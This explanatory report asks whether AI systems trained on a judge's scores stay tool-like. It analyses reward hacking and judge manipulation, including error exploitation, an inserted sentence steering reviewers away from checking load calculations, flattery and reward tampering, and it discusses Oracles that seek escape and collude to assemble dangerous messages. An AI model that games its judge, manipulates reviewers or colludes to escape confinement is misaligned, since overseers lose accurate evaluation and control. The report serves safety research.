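# Is an AI system's influence on its judge small enough for the system to count as a tool?

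## What does it mean for an AI system to aim at its output, and what changes when a judge scores it?

Developers often cannot write a formula for what makes an AI system's output good, such as what makes a legal memo sound or a summary clear. Instead, they have a judge, either a person or a second AI model, score the outputs, and then train the system on the scores. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, commonly go through this kind of training after they have learned to continue text. Developers hope that the scores will make the system aim at good outputs. But the judge produces the score after reading the output, and an output may receive a high score for reasons other than being good. Training on scores might therefore produce a system that aims to influence its judge. How seriously to take that possibility bears on an older question, whether people can use powerful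 AI systems as tools.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction between tools and agents into the debate on AI risk in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A forum user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the user to follow or discard it. It has, he wrote, "no reason to try to 'trick' me". Tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes the action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for its user. Karnofsky argued that because the calculation is usually a separate step in software,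 programmers can display it without executing the action. He expected even a generally intelligent system to work this way by default.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that such a tool would be far from trivial, and that it was not obviously the way to build general AI. A forum post from eleven years later, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, summarizes his reply and that of the essayist Gwern, who argued that systems that act on their own would outcompete tools because they would be more intelligent and worth more money. Commenters on the post credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI, and Gwern with foreseeing the rush to turn it into agents.

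Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* observes that even a system confined to answering questions might manipulate its users into asking easy ones. A comment on Karnofsky's text explains how this could happen. The program's calculation step requires a prediction of what follows from an action, and the program could predict either what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if it prints the action on a screen. If it predicts the consequences of printing, its calculation includes the text's effects on the reader. The program is then choosing text for its effects on people, so the fact that it only displays text doesn't guarantee that it is a tool.

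From here on, this report therefore uses a narrower idea, based on how a system selects its outputs, regardless of what happens to them afterwards. A system is *output-directed* if it selects outputs for properties of the output itself, as a chess program selects moves for the positions they lead to. It is *world-directed* if it selects outputs for the effects they will have on the world, including on the judge. Real systems may mix the two, so being a tool is a matter of degree. A system is *tool-like* if it is output-directed enough to have no practical reason to steer people or events.

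Outputs alone often don't show which kind of system produced them, because the difference may appear only when the situation changes. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on what it means to say a system has a goal, compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One searches possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the search program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to almost anyone.

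### Training from a score

Suppose a system receives the engineering documents for a footbridge and writes a 1,000-word assessment of the design. A judge scores the assessment with a whole number from 0 to 9.

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which systems learn from rewards, turns such numbers into training as follows. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several assessments of the same design, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge scores each of them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the better-scoring texts become a little more probable and the worse-scoring ones a little less. The cycle repeats over many designs. In this simple arrangement nothing passes from the judge to the policy except the digit. If an assessment scored 8 and contained both a sharp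 remark about fatigue in the welds and a pompous opening sentence, the algorithm makes both more probable, whichever of them earned the 8. (Developers can also use scores without changing any weights, by having the policy write twenty assessments and keeping the one that scores highest.)

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *observed* reward, which the system receives, from the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the system's designers had in mind. In the footbridge case, the observed reward is the digit. The intended reward is the number that a perfect measure of the assessment's quality would return. This measure, called *ground truth*, does not depend on the judge.

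A judge's score creates a problem for the idea of an output-directed system. The score is an effect of the text on something in the world, either a person who read it or a computer that processed it. In a literal sense, then, every policy that learns from a judge learns to produce effects. A reader of the essay on goal-directed behavior raised a similar difficulty, asking why doing what another agent likes should not count as a goal like any other. A reply conceded that it should, but maintained that the distinction still mattered.

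How much trouble this makes depends on the judge. Consider a *frozen judge*, a judge model that developers do not update during training and that keeps no memory between verdicts. Write *o* for the output and *J(o)* for its score. (If the verdict varies from one reading to the next, let *J(o)* be the average.) The score is then a fixed function of the text. Training moves the policy towards outputs with high *J(o)*, and one can split that score into two parts,

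J(o) = q(o) + e(o),

where *q(o)* is the ground truth on the same scale and *e(o)* is the judge's error. A text may reach 9 because *q* is high or because *e* is. Even when the text fools the judge completely, the policy has still done nothing more than find a high value of a function of outputs.

A human judge changes over time, because people remember what they read, talk to colleagues and act on their conclusions. The score of the assessment *o_t*, written on occasion *t*, therefore also depends on *s_t*, the state of the judge and the judge's surroundings at that time. The score takes the form *J(o_t, s_t)*, and the next state *s_{t+1}* depends in part on *o_t*. An assessment written in March can thus raise the scores of April's assessments through its effect on the world, by changing the person who reads them. Whether training favours such a text depends mainly on whether the algorithm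 credits the March text with the April scores.

Having a fixed function as the judge does not by itself make a system harmless. If a person began every reading in exactly the same state, a text's effect on them would also be a function of the text, but nobody would call a system harmless because it had found the words that work best on that person. With a frozen judge, the function stays the same from one output to the next, and everything the score depends on happens within a single evaluation. The policy therefore gains nothing by changing what engineers believe about footbridges, the firm's review rules, or anything else outside that evaluation. This is a reason to expect tool-like behaviour towards the rest of the world, though not to expect good assessments.

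It also assumes that the output reaches the judge only as text to assess. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, which a capable system might tamper with. They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets particular sequences of play execute arbitrary code, so a player could in principle set the score directly. *J* is not fixed for a policy with that kind of access to the judge's computer.

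### Three forms of judge influence

*Judge influence* is any way in which an output raises its score other than by being better at the task. It takes three forms.

The mildest kind is *error exploitation*, in which the output has a feature that the judge overrates, and the judge assesses it in the usual way. If the judge gives too much credit for citations of building standards, the policy may come to cite a dozen, including several that have nothing to do with footbridges. The judge reads the text as it reads any other and scores it too high.

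*Steering the assessment* goes further, because the output changes how the judge assesses it. The text might contain the sentence "An independent office has already verified all load calculations, so reviewers should concentrate on clarity." A judge that believes this skips the arithmetic, which contains the mistake. The judge assesses the next output, which lacks the sentence, as usual.

*Lasting influence* changes the judge or its surroundings in ways that persist after the verdict. For example, over several assessments, the policy's texts persuade a human reviewer that fatigue in welds is rarely worth discussing. Afterwards, assessments that omit it score better, even if they contain no persuasion. The reviewer may also rewrite the firm's scoring guide, which extends the influence to colleagues who never read the original texts.

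Error exploitation and steering are both still possible with a frozen judge, and *J(o)* includes the effects of both. Lasting influence on the judge itself is impossible by definition. However, developers also read outputs, and may replace the judge or edit its instructions because of what they read.

The categories Everitt and colleagues use for reward tampering loosely match these forms. They set aside what they call gaming, which is close to error exploitation: a system collects reward that the reward function gives in error. They then study influence on the information the reward function receives, and influence on the reward function itself or on the human feedback that shapes it. Their examples are small grid worlds in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. In one, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and the reward function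 counts the pictures. In another, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and a visit to the user would correct it. The agent that collects the most observed reward exerts lasting influence by changing the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, and then gathers both. Steering the assessment has no exact counterpart, because these simple reward functions, unlike judges that read prose, have no reading procedure that an output could redirect.

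### The counterfactual test

Suppose the system has learned to open its assessments with a paragraph on the design firm's good safety record. The paragraph may inform the reader, and it may also make the judge lenient. To find out which effect explains why the system includes the paragraph, one can ask whether it would choose the same output if that output could not affect how the judge assesses it.

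The test removes only the suspect influence, because a score that did not depend on the text at all would give no reason to prefer any text. For lasting influence, we hold the judge's later state at what it would have been had the judge never seen the text. For steering, we hold the judge's procedure fixed, so that the judge checks the arithmetic whatever the text claims. Error exploitation leaves the procedure alone, so we correct the score itself and give the suspect feature only the credit it deserves. If the paragraph on the safety record then disappears, the system had included it because of its effect on the judge.

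*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in much the same way. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he foresaw. He would have left the garage alone if the payment had been certain anyway, so he intended to get the payment. The destruction of the car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

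One of their examples comes close to the case of a judge. A recommender system earns a reward of 1 whenever a user watches what it offers. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system knows which each user prefers. Every user will also watch a third kind of content that is addictive. A helpful policy of offering each user their preferred genre earns full reward, but so does a manipulative policy of offering everyone the addictive content. If the user is replaced with a hypothetical one who isn't tempted by addictive content, the helpful policy still earns 1 every time and the manipulative one earns nothing.

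The test is hard to apply to a trained policy, for a reason that *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains with a thermostat. The paper counts a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different consequences. If a heater is rewired so that it cools, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known of the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same holds for most policies trained with reinforcement learning. After training ends, a policy will keep writing its flattering paragraph even for a judge on whom flattery has no effect. The test therefore has to cover the training process, which means training a second policy in a setting without the influence and comparing what the two write.

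Even then, a negative result has limits. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's beliefs and utility only if the agent is robustly optimal, which real policies are not. If a policy never produced the sentence about the independent office during training, the test will find no steering, but more training may still lead the policy to produce it.

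### Incentives and side effects

Because retraining is expensive, it would be useful to know beforehand which influences training could favour. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to read this off a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the system's decision *D*, a node for the utility *U* that it maximizes, and nodes for other relevant variables, with arrows showing causal influence. There can be an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if and only if a directed path runs from *D* through *X* to *U*. This means that the decision must be able to change *X*, and that change must be able to affect the score.

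Formally, let *U_{X_d}* be the utility that would result if *X* took the value it has under decision *d*, while *d* had no other effects. The system has an incentive to control *X* if, for every optimal policy and given what the system observes, the expected value of *U_{X_d}* differs from that of *U* for some decision *d*. In other words, if the system could choose its influence on *X* separately from its decision's other effects, that choice would change its expected utility.

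Effects off the path to the score are side effects, however large or regular. Reading 1,000 words about welds may make a reviewer late for lunch every time. If lunch doesn't affect the score, the system has no incentive to delay it. But if hungry reviewers score more harshly, the diagram has an arrow from lunch to the score, and the system has an incentive to control when the reviewer eats. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an intention to cause an outcome exactly when it allows a control incentive on that outcome, so the two approaches agree about what a side effect is.

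The main example in the incentives paper is again a recommender, this time one rewarded for clicks. Its posts change users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system can have an incentive to change opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. Changing the user's actual opinions then no longer affects the reward. Similarly, when a frozen judge model stands in for the reviewers, a policy that writes footbridge assessments has no incentive to change what any human reviewer thinks.

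A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the score may not depend on the variable, as Everitt and colleagues stress in their work on reward tampering. A more serious qualification concerns where the judge model came from. Kenton and colleagues reconsider the same recommender and ask what happens if developers fit the click model to past users' behaviour, as is common. If people had reacted differently to manipulative posts, the data would have been different, and so would the model and the policy trained on it. By their criterion, the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram contains no path through anyone's opinions. The incentives paper had made its claim on the condition that the model predicts what the *original* user would click, leaving out any change of mind caused by earlier posts.

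The same thing can happen with the footbridge. Suppose human reviewers used to give an extra point to assessments that praised the designers. If developers fit a judge model to those ratings, it will give the extra point too, and the policy will learn to praise the designers. No person takes part in this training, yet the policy learns a technique that works on people and will keep using it on those who later read its assessments. Its influence is limited, because it can exploit only the reactions that the judge model reproduces, and it can't adjust to a reader who has since grown suspicious of praise.

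A judge's scores may also reflect aims about the world more openly. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which one component, the actor, takes whichever action another component, the critic, rates highest, while the critic learns to predict the reward that will follow in the environment. The actor alone only follows the critic's advice. But a diagram that doesn't show the actor as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its environment, since the critic's ratings are about that environment. Likewise, if the footbridge judge scored each assessment by the predicted chance that the client will approve the design, the policy would be maximizing a fixed function of text, but it would in effect be writing to win approvals. Freezing a judge keeps the function from changing but doesn't determine what it rewards.

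All of these verdicts depend on what the analyst decides to draw. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of its arguments is that behaviour seldom distinguishes a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. Similarly, a policy that writes good assessments may be aiming at good assessments or at assessments that this judge marks 9, and the two coincide wherever the judge marks well. The paper adds that the calculations soon become intractable when agents influence each other. A policy and a human judge who learns what to expect from it are in that situation. These arguments are a reason not to attach a single number to how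 output-directed a system is. They are a weaker objection to the counterfactual test, which checks only whether one specified change in the judge would lead to different texts.

### What "negligible" leaves open

Someone who accepts all this may still call an output's influence on its judge negligible. They could mean that the channel can carry little information. This is usually measured by *bandwidth*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct messages the channel allows, and the 1,000 words that go to the judge allow vastly more messages than the single digit that comes back. They could also mean that there is little *optimization pressure*, so training or selection does little to shift outputs towards those that score highly, or that little harm follows.

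The room an output gives a system to influence its judge can differ from how much of that room the system learns to use. A long essay gives plenty of room to influence a reader, but a lightly trained system may use almost none of it. A one-word answer gives very little, but if one particular word always adds a point to the score, a heavily trained system will learn to use it. Neither quantity determines how much harm the influence does. Citing a dozen irrelevant building standards wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while one sentence that keeps a reviewer from checking the load calculations could lead to a bridge collapse.

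## Why might an output's influence on its judge be too small to matter?

The strongest case for disregarding judge influence combines arguments that several people made separately, and not all of them had judges in mind. It has four premises:

1. A system rewarded for good outputs learns a direct route from problem to solution, because choosing outputs for their effects on the world is more complicated.
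2. Any pressure that leaks into training from outside the task is orders of magnitude weaker than the pressure to do the task well.
3. Training can strengthen only what a system already does now and then, and some systems never do anything that would influence a judge.
4. Developers can optimize advice for the results it would have if followed, without optimizing it to win acceptance.

If all four hold, training on a judge's scores should produce a policy that does its task well and influences its judge so little that developers can treat it as tool-like.

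### The direct route to a solution

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), a report by Jeremy Gillen and a colleague, prompted the argument from simplicity. The report argues that AI systems able to do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project will pursue outcomes in the world, and that current training methods can't specify those outcomes precisely enough for safety. A commenter objected that science might be more like chess. A chess program reliably finds strong moves but does nothing to avoid being switched off, because it optimizes only within the game. Similarly, a research system could select its outputs for scientific value without considering what anyone will do with them. A good reactor design may well lead to a reactor, but training that doesn't reward this effect doesn't select designs for it.

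The commenter thinks an AI system is directly dangerous only if it is world-directed. Such a system has to predict people and events. If a problem doesn't require those predictions, training should find a simpler solution. In chess, for example, any thought about the world outside the game takes capacity away from choosing moves. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, would therefore remove such thinking long before it became advanced enough to interfere with training.

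In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related claim about AI systems for engineering design. He expects optimization to work against off-task activity because such activity reduces efficiency. He also holds that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge of the world, as in machine translation, where more knowledge improves the translations without giving the system further aims.

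How far the chess analogy applies depends on why chess programs are so narrow. Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), had argued that a program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the board towards victory, which is a kind of wanting that shows in behaviour. A reader replied that the program does nothing to stop someone from turning the board over mid-game. Another participant attributed this to the program's inputs and outputs, which let it learn only about positions and moves. A model that has learned from most of what people have written, and can output any text, doesn't have these limits. Under extreme pressure never to lose at chess, it might find a strategy outside the game, and the easiest would be to refuse to play.

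Gillen gave two reasons why current chess programs are safe. The rules make it easy to restrict the program to legal moves, and knowledge of anything beyond the board doesn't help it win. A policy that writes footbridge assessments meets neither condition, because it can write any sentence, and knowledge of what reviewers tend to approve of would help it score well.

The commenter had added a caveat to the original argument that developers may need to take care not to evaluate outputs in a way that rewards real-world effects. Gillen's co-author thought that human evaluation almost unavoidably rewards such effects. No formula measures a research paper's scientific value, so people read the paper and consider whether it helps with their own projects and whether they find it convincing. A system that does well therefore has to think about people. He added that it might still not end up pursuing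 their approval for its own sake. The commenter agreed that rewarding real-world effects was a reason for concern, but denied that merely knowing about the world leads a system to form goals about it.

That denial is plausible, but it is more convincing for lasting influence on the judge than for exploiting the judge's errors. A policy that tries to change a reviewer's views in March to earn better scores in April needs some understanding of how the reviewer will change. This makes the policy complicated, so a preference for simple solutions makes it less likely to be learned. Exploiting the judge's errors, however, can be simpler than doing the task. A policy can add a dozen citations of building standards without modeling the reviewer or doing any engineering, and if the judge overrates citations, a preference for simple solutions will favor adding them.

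### Defining success without its consequences

Gillen's main reply was that no direct route exists for the most useful tasks. *Without fundamental advances* distinguishes giving someone exact instructions for a cake from telling them to bake one and leaving them to work out the steps. A cure for cancer is like the second case, because nobody knows the steps and designers can describe only the result, such as a treatment that removes all of a patient's cancer cells without otherwise harming the patient. The same is true of a fusion rocket. Gillen asked how a system could reject a design that fails because of a weakness in the metal without considering what would happen when someone built it.

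He saw one possible loophole, which was for the system to judge its design by what would happen in a hypothetical world where imaginary engineers build the rocket and it flies. That world would be similar enough to ours to test the design, but different enough that a harmful plan made there would not work here. The commenter agreed that this was roughly what they had in mind for engineering, and suggested leaving some things out of the simulation, such as detailed political risks of people blocking construction.

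Gillen then asked why this would be simpler. The hypothetical definition seemed to him just as complex as the real one, both in the computation it requires and in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The commenter replied with the more modest claim that ignoring an output's actual effects is simpler than accounting for them when the problem doesn't depend on them. Gillen granted this for chess and formal theorem-proving. For a cancer cure, he thought a definition of success that doesn't mention the future might exist, but that designers don't know it and it would probably be complicated. He also thought savings in computation mattered little, because a system's usefulness depends mainly on how well it copes with obstacles it hasn't met before.

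This reply does real damage to the simplicity argument for projects that a system carries through to the end. It does less damage where a judge only reads proposals, because training then rewards neither a cured patient nor an imaginary one. It rewards a verdict on a text. *Without fundamental advances* itself supplies a definition that brings out the difference. A goal is consequentialist if, once one knows the relevant future state *S*, the actions *A* that led there reveal nothing more about whether the system achieved its goal *G*. In the notation of information theory,

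I(G; A | S) = 0,

where *I* is the information that *G* and *A* carry about each other, given *S*. A frozen judge's score doesn't meet this condition. It depends on the wording of the proposal, whatever later happens to the patient. A policy can therefore score well without aiming at any future outcome. The trouble is that the verdict may be a poor guide to the cure. If only the consequences could show whether a proposal is good, and the judge has to decide before they arrive, the judge must rely partly on how the proposal reads.

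A system can also reason about consequences without being world-directed. Designing a good rocket requires predicting how metal behaves under stress, and a system can make those predictions while choosing a design for the design's own properties. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay argued more generally that a system may be good at finding the action that would produce the most of some quantity without wanting that quantity, and that it may apply the same procedures if asked about a different quantity. Another accepted Soares's link between ability and wanting for planning tasks, in which the system has to keep recovering from unexpected events, but was less sure that it holds for design tasks.

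Drexler offers developers a way to stay on the design side. His design system has parts that talk with the client, turn wishes into technical specifications, generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications. None of these parts has the task of bringing about a state of the world. He similarly divides cancer research into many separate tasks in modelling, experiment and project management, and no single system is instructed to cure cancer. People oversee the investments, the experiments on living subjects and the clinical use.

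Research doesn't always divide into pieces that a judge can assess. *Without fundamental advances* considers an assistant that does the equivalent of four hours of human work at a time. If a mathematical proof would take a person twelve hours, the first third may look like progress even though a human supervisor can't tell whether it will lead to a proof. A judge has to score that piece on how promising it looks, and it may look more promising than it is.

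In a later comment on the report, Gillen says he would now start from the need for true beliefs about reality rather than from goals, because readers too easily overinterpret talk of goals, though he considers the two framings equivalent in the end. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a later dialogue that included Gillen, one speaker stresses that a system needn't have a single degree of consequentialism. It might choose chess moves by explicit look-ahead and make other choices in some other way. Similarly, a policy could plan ahead carefully within a design without considering its reader.

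### How weak is the leakage?

The premise that leakage is weak comes from another reader of Gillen's report, who considered a system trained only on actions within one domain. Some optimization pressure would still come from outside the task, through costs such as those of computing time or synthesizing chemicals. The reader expected this leakage to involve orders of magnitude less optimization than the task, and not to matter before "godlike AI". Gillen replied that he didn't fully understand the point and didn't think his argument relied on such leakage.

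In an exchange about how a leak of this kind might work in chess programs, one participant imagined a program that searches ahead through possible moves and learns from how well its evaluations turn out. Some ways of searching happen to use more of the computer's resources, which improves the evaluations, so training reinforces those ways of searching. The program might eventually learn to shut down other processes on the machine. A critic answered that this depends on details of how the program runs and how the operating system allocates resources. If so, the strength of such a leak varies between machines, and no general argument can establish how strong it is.

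The reader made this claim about costs like these, and applying it to judges is an extension. The cost of computing is usually a minor term in the task's reward, if it is included at all. A judge's error, however, is part of the score, and the training algorithm rewards the whole score.

A simple model shows how accurate a judge would have to be for the extended claim to hold. Suppose the policy writes many assessments of the same bridge. Their quality *q* varies with standard deviation σ_q, and the judge's error *e* varies with standard deviation σ_e. Assume that both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. If an assessment scores *d* points above the average, the expected part of that lead due to error is

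d × σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

If σ_q is 1 point and σ_e is 0.1, error accounts for about 1 per cent of the lead, and leakage is about 100 times weaker than the task. If σ_e is 0.5, error accounts for 20 per cent of the lead.

The share of the lead that comes from error can also grow during training without the judge getting any worse. Once the policy consistently writes competent assessments, they differ less in quality. If σ_q falls to 0.5 while σ_e stays at 0.5, half of the lead comes from error. Only errors that the judge would repeat on a second reading count here, because the policy can't learn from errors that vary at random. The formula also treats errors as independent of quality, which they probably aren't. For example, a judge may overrate confident prose most when the engineering behind it is weak.

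Some judges will make large errors because they have little time. *Without fundamental advances* calculates how long a researcher could spend on each piece of work if the four-hour assistant is to speed up research thirtyfold. A researcher working twelve hours a day would need 360 hours' worth of work from it, or 90 four-hour pieces, and would have eight minutes for each. The researcher can hardly check four hours of novel science in that time, and will have to rely on the assistant's explanation of it.

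Leakage can still matter when it is weak relative to the task. A habit that adds a tenth of a point to an output's score may spread through a policy's outputs if nothing pushes the other way. How fast it spreads depends on the size of the advantage and the amount of training. The premise therefore needs a limit on the total pressure from leakage, as well as on its ratio to the pressure from the task.

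### Behaviour that never occurs

Training can't reward what a policy never does. A comment on consent-based reinforcement learning, a proposal that gives a judge a say over a model's training updates, illustrates this with a delivery robot. The robot could in theory write a persuasive message on the pavement for its judge to read, but it has no sequence of easier steps by which to learn this, so training has no early attempts to reinforce.

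Suppose the message takes 200 correct movements, and the robot's random variation gets each one right one time in ten. The robot would write the message, on average, once in 10^200 attempts. Training wouldn't help it get there gradually, because half a message earns no more reward than a scratch on the pavement.

The same comment argues that language models, by contrast, are much better placed to game a judge. Its writer expects Goodhart's law to apply, meaning that a measure stops being reliable once people or systems optimize for it. A language model has been trained on advertisements, sermons, job applications and closing speeches to juries, so it produces flattery and false assurances before any judge has scored it. If one assessment in a thousand opens with a flattering remark about the reviewer's expertise, a training run of 100,000 assessments will contain about a hundred such remarks.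 A slightly flattering sentence may also score slightly higher than a neutral one, which would let training increase flattery in small steps that the robot's training lacks.

Even for the robot, the argument applies better to persuasion than to exploiting the judge's errors. If a camera judges whether a parcel has reached the door, the robot might learn to set parcels down where the camera's angle hides a two-metre gap. Its placements vary a little between deliveries, so training can select those that fool the camera. The barrier depends on the particular influence and on the policy's outputs, so developers can't assume that a system unable to persuade its judge is also unable to mislead it.

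Gillen later gave a reason not to infer too much from a small amount of training by a judge. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he says it was a mistake to tie danger to the amount of reinforcement learning. He argues that a highly capable system's algorithm must already contain some goal-directedness, however developers produced it. His argument is contested, since it relies on the same link between capability and goals that the commenter on his report rejected. But it points to a gap in the argument from weak pressure, because a policy might already have a tendency to influence people from earlier training, and a judge's scores would then only have to leave that tendency in place.

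### Results and acceptance

Drexler considers advisory systems, which affect the world through their clients' decisions. If developers optimize advice to produce results, they also optimize it to be followed, since advice that the client ignores produces no results. This would give the system an incentive to misrepresent costs and risks. Drexler proposes optimizing instead for the results *conditional on* the client following the advice.

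Let *p(a)* be the probability that the client follows advice *a*, and *V(a)* the expected value of the results if they do. Assume for simplicity that ignored advice is worth nothing. A system that optimizes for results maximizes *p(a)V(a)*, while Drexler's system maximizes *V(a)*. Suppose an adviser can recommend a thorough repair of the footbridge, worth 100, or a cosmetic one, worth 70. It can describe the thorough repair plainly or exaggerate the danger of delaying it, and it can describe the cosmetic repair in flattering terms.

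| Advice | Chance the client follows it | Value if followed | Value when optimizing for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough repair, plain description | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Thorough repair, exaggerated danger | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Cosmetic repair, flattering description | 0.9 | 70 | 63 |

A system that optimizes for results chooses the exaggeration, and if it couldn't exaggerate, it would recommend the worse repair. Drexler's system recommends the thorough repair and is indifferent between the two ways of describing it. As Drexler claims, this gives the system no reason to manipulate the client. But the objective doesn't penalize manipulation either, so it won't correct a policy that already tends to exaggerate.

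The argument also depends on an assumption about who follows the advice. Drexler relies on the fact that the value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how probable the action is. But the wording of the advice can change which clients act, as well as how many. Suppose developers estimate *V(a)* by averaging the results of the clients who followed the advice. A description that scares off every client with a badly corroded bridge will raise the average, because only the easy cases remain. To avoid this, developers would have to estimate the results as if every client had followed the advice.

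A more serious problem for a judged system is that someone has to estimate *V(a)*. Drexler's method removes the policy's incentive to win over the client, but if a judge makes the estimate by reading the advice, the policy still gains by making the judge think the repair will go well. Drexler recognizes a related limit when he says that avoiding harmful options depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. His method works best where the estimate comes from measured results, or from a simulation that the wording of the advice can't affect.

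Drexler suggests that advisers offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, leaving out any option that another beats on every count. The client then makes the trade-offs, and the system doesn't promote any one option. He doubts that the market will reward such restraint. If developers compete on demand for their systems' outputs, the most popular advice may be the most seductive, just as news stories can spread whether or not they are true. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his report four years later, he wrote that the scenarios in this part of the report had not yet occurred, and that diverse advisers who don't collude could be valuable.

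### What experiments could settle

The four premises call for different kinds of evidence. Drexler's claim about conditional results is mathematical, so no experiment will overturn it, but experiments can test whether a given training setup satisfies its assumptions. Developers could pick at random which pieces of advice to carry out, at least in simulation, and compare the results with the judge's estimates. If the estimates exceed the results by more for persuasively written advice than for plain advice, the policy can benefit from persuasion. Gillen's claim that designers can define some successes only by their consequences is mainly conceptual, and one could refute it for a particular task by writing a working definition that doesn't refer to consequences.

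Researchers could test the role of simplicity more directly by giving a judge two known weaknesses of equal value. A policy could exploit one with a stock phrase, but could exploit the other only by changing how the judge scores later outputs. If the commenter is right, the policy should learn to exploit the first quickly and the second late or never. The experiment would be most informative if it covered models of increasing ability, because Gillen's objection concerns systems far more capable than those for which the shortcut is obviously easier.

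To assess leakage, researchers would need to compare the judge's stable error with the real differences in quality between a policy's outputs. This requires ground truth for a sample of outputs. They would also have to repeat the measurement during training, since the ratio of error to quality differences can rise even if the judge stays the same.

Variation looks the easiest to check, because researchers can sample a policy's outputs before training and count the attempts at influence. But if 10,000 independent outputs contain no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A training run of a million outputs might then contain 300 attempts, and the judge could reward any of them.

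## How much influence can a narrow channel carry?

Confidence that an output barely influences its judge rests partly on the idea that the influence must pass through a narrow channel. A judged system has two channels. The policy can affect the judge through the output, and the score carries information about what the judge rewards back into training.

### Counting the bits

A whole number from 0 to 9 has ten possible values, so the footbridge judge's score carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. It usually carries less. For example, if the judge gives half of all assessments a 7 and the other half an 8, each score carries one bit.

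The number of bits the assessment itself carries depends on which texts are possible. Ordinary English is predictable enough that each word carries only roughly 2.6 bits, so the assessment's 1,000 words carry about 2,600 bits, nearly 800 times as many as the score. If each word could be any of 10,000 dictionary words, the assessment would carry about 13,300 bits, but nearly all of those possible texts would be gibberish.

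The score channel is narrow only for a single output. Over a training run of 100,000 assessments, scores with ten possible values can carry up to 332,000 bits, or about 40 kilobytes. Identifying which of 1,000 phrases pleases the judge most takes about 10 bits, though training needs many more scores to find it because assessments differ in other ways and judges are inconsistent. Replacing the ten values with a pass or fail would make training learn about the judge more slowly, but it wouldn't change how an output can influence the judge once the policy has learned it.

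### Lists of permitted answers

Designers can narrow the output channel by restricting what the system can write. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied this to an Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assumed that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escaping confinement above everything else, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. If the Oracle could write anything, it would give that answer. Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* can only choose from a list *L* of answers that the designers consider safe, which in the extreme case contains just "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

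Such an Oracle can still be useful. If *L* is a list of companies, the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. When the chosen company comes *r*-th, the Oracle receives the reward

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The design also works with a judge. If *L* is a list of research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the Oracle's choice together with a project picked at random, then rewarding the Oracle for how much better its choice turned out. That comparison can be entirely subjective. But the judge compares the projects themselves, and the Oracle has no text in which to argue for its choice.

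The design is safe only if the Oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Several Oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. People would then read one of 1,024 combined messages, which may be dangerous even though every 5-bit message is safe on its own. If the designers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, the Oracles cannot collude. If they can check only the complete answer, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain from the resulting escape.

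A written assessment is an extreme case of this problem, because it consists of 1,000 words chosen from a dictionary in which every word is harmless. With a human judge, combinations of words across several assessments can matter, whereas with a frozen judge only combinations within a single output do.

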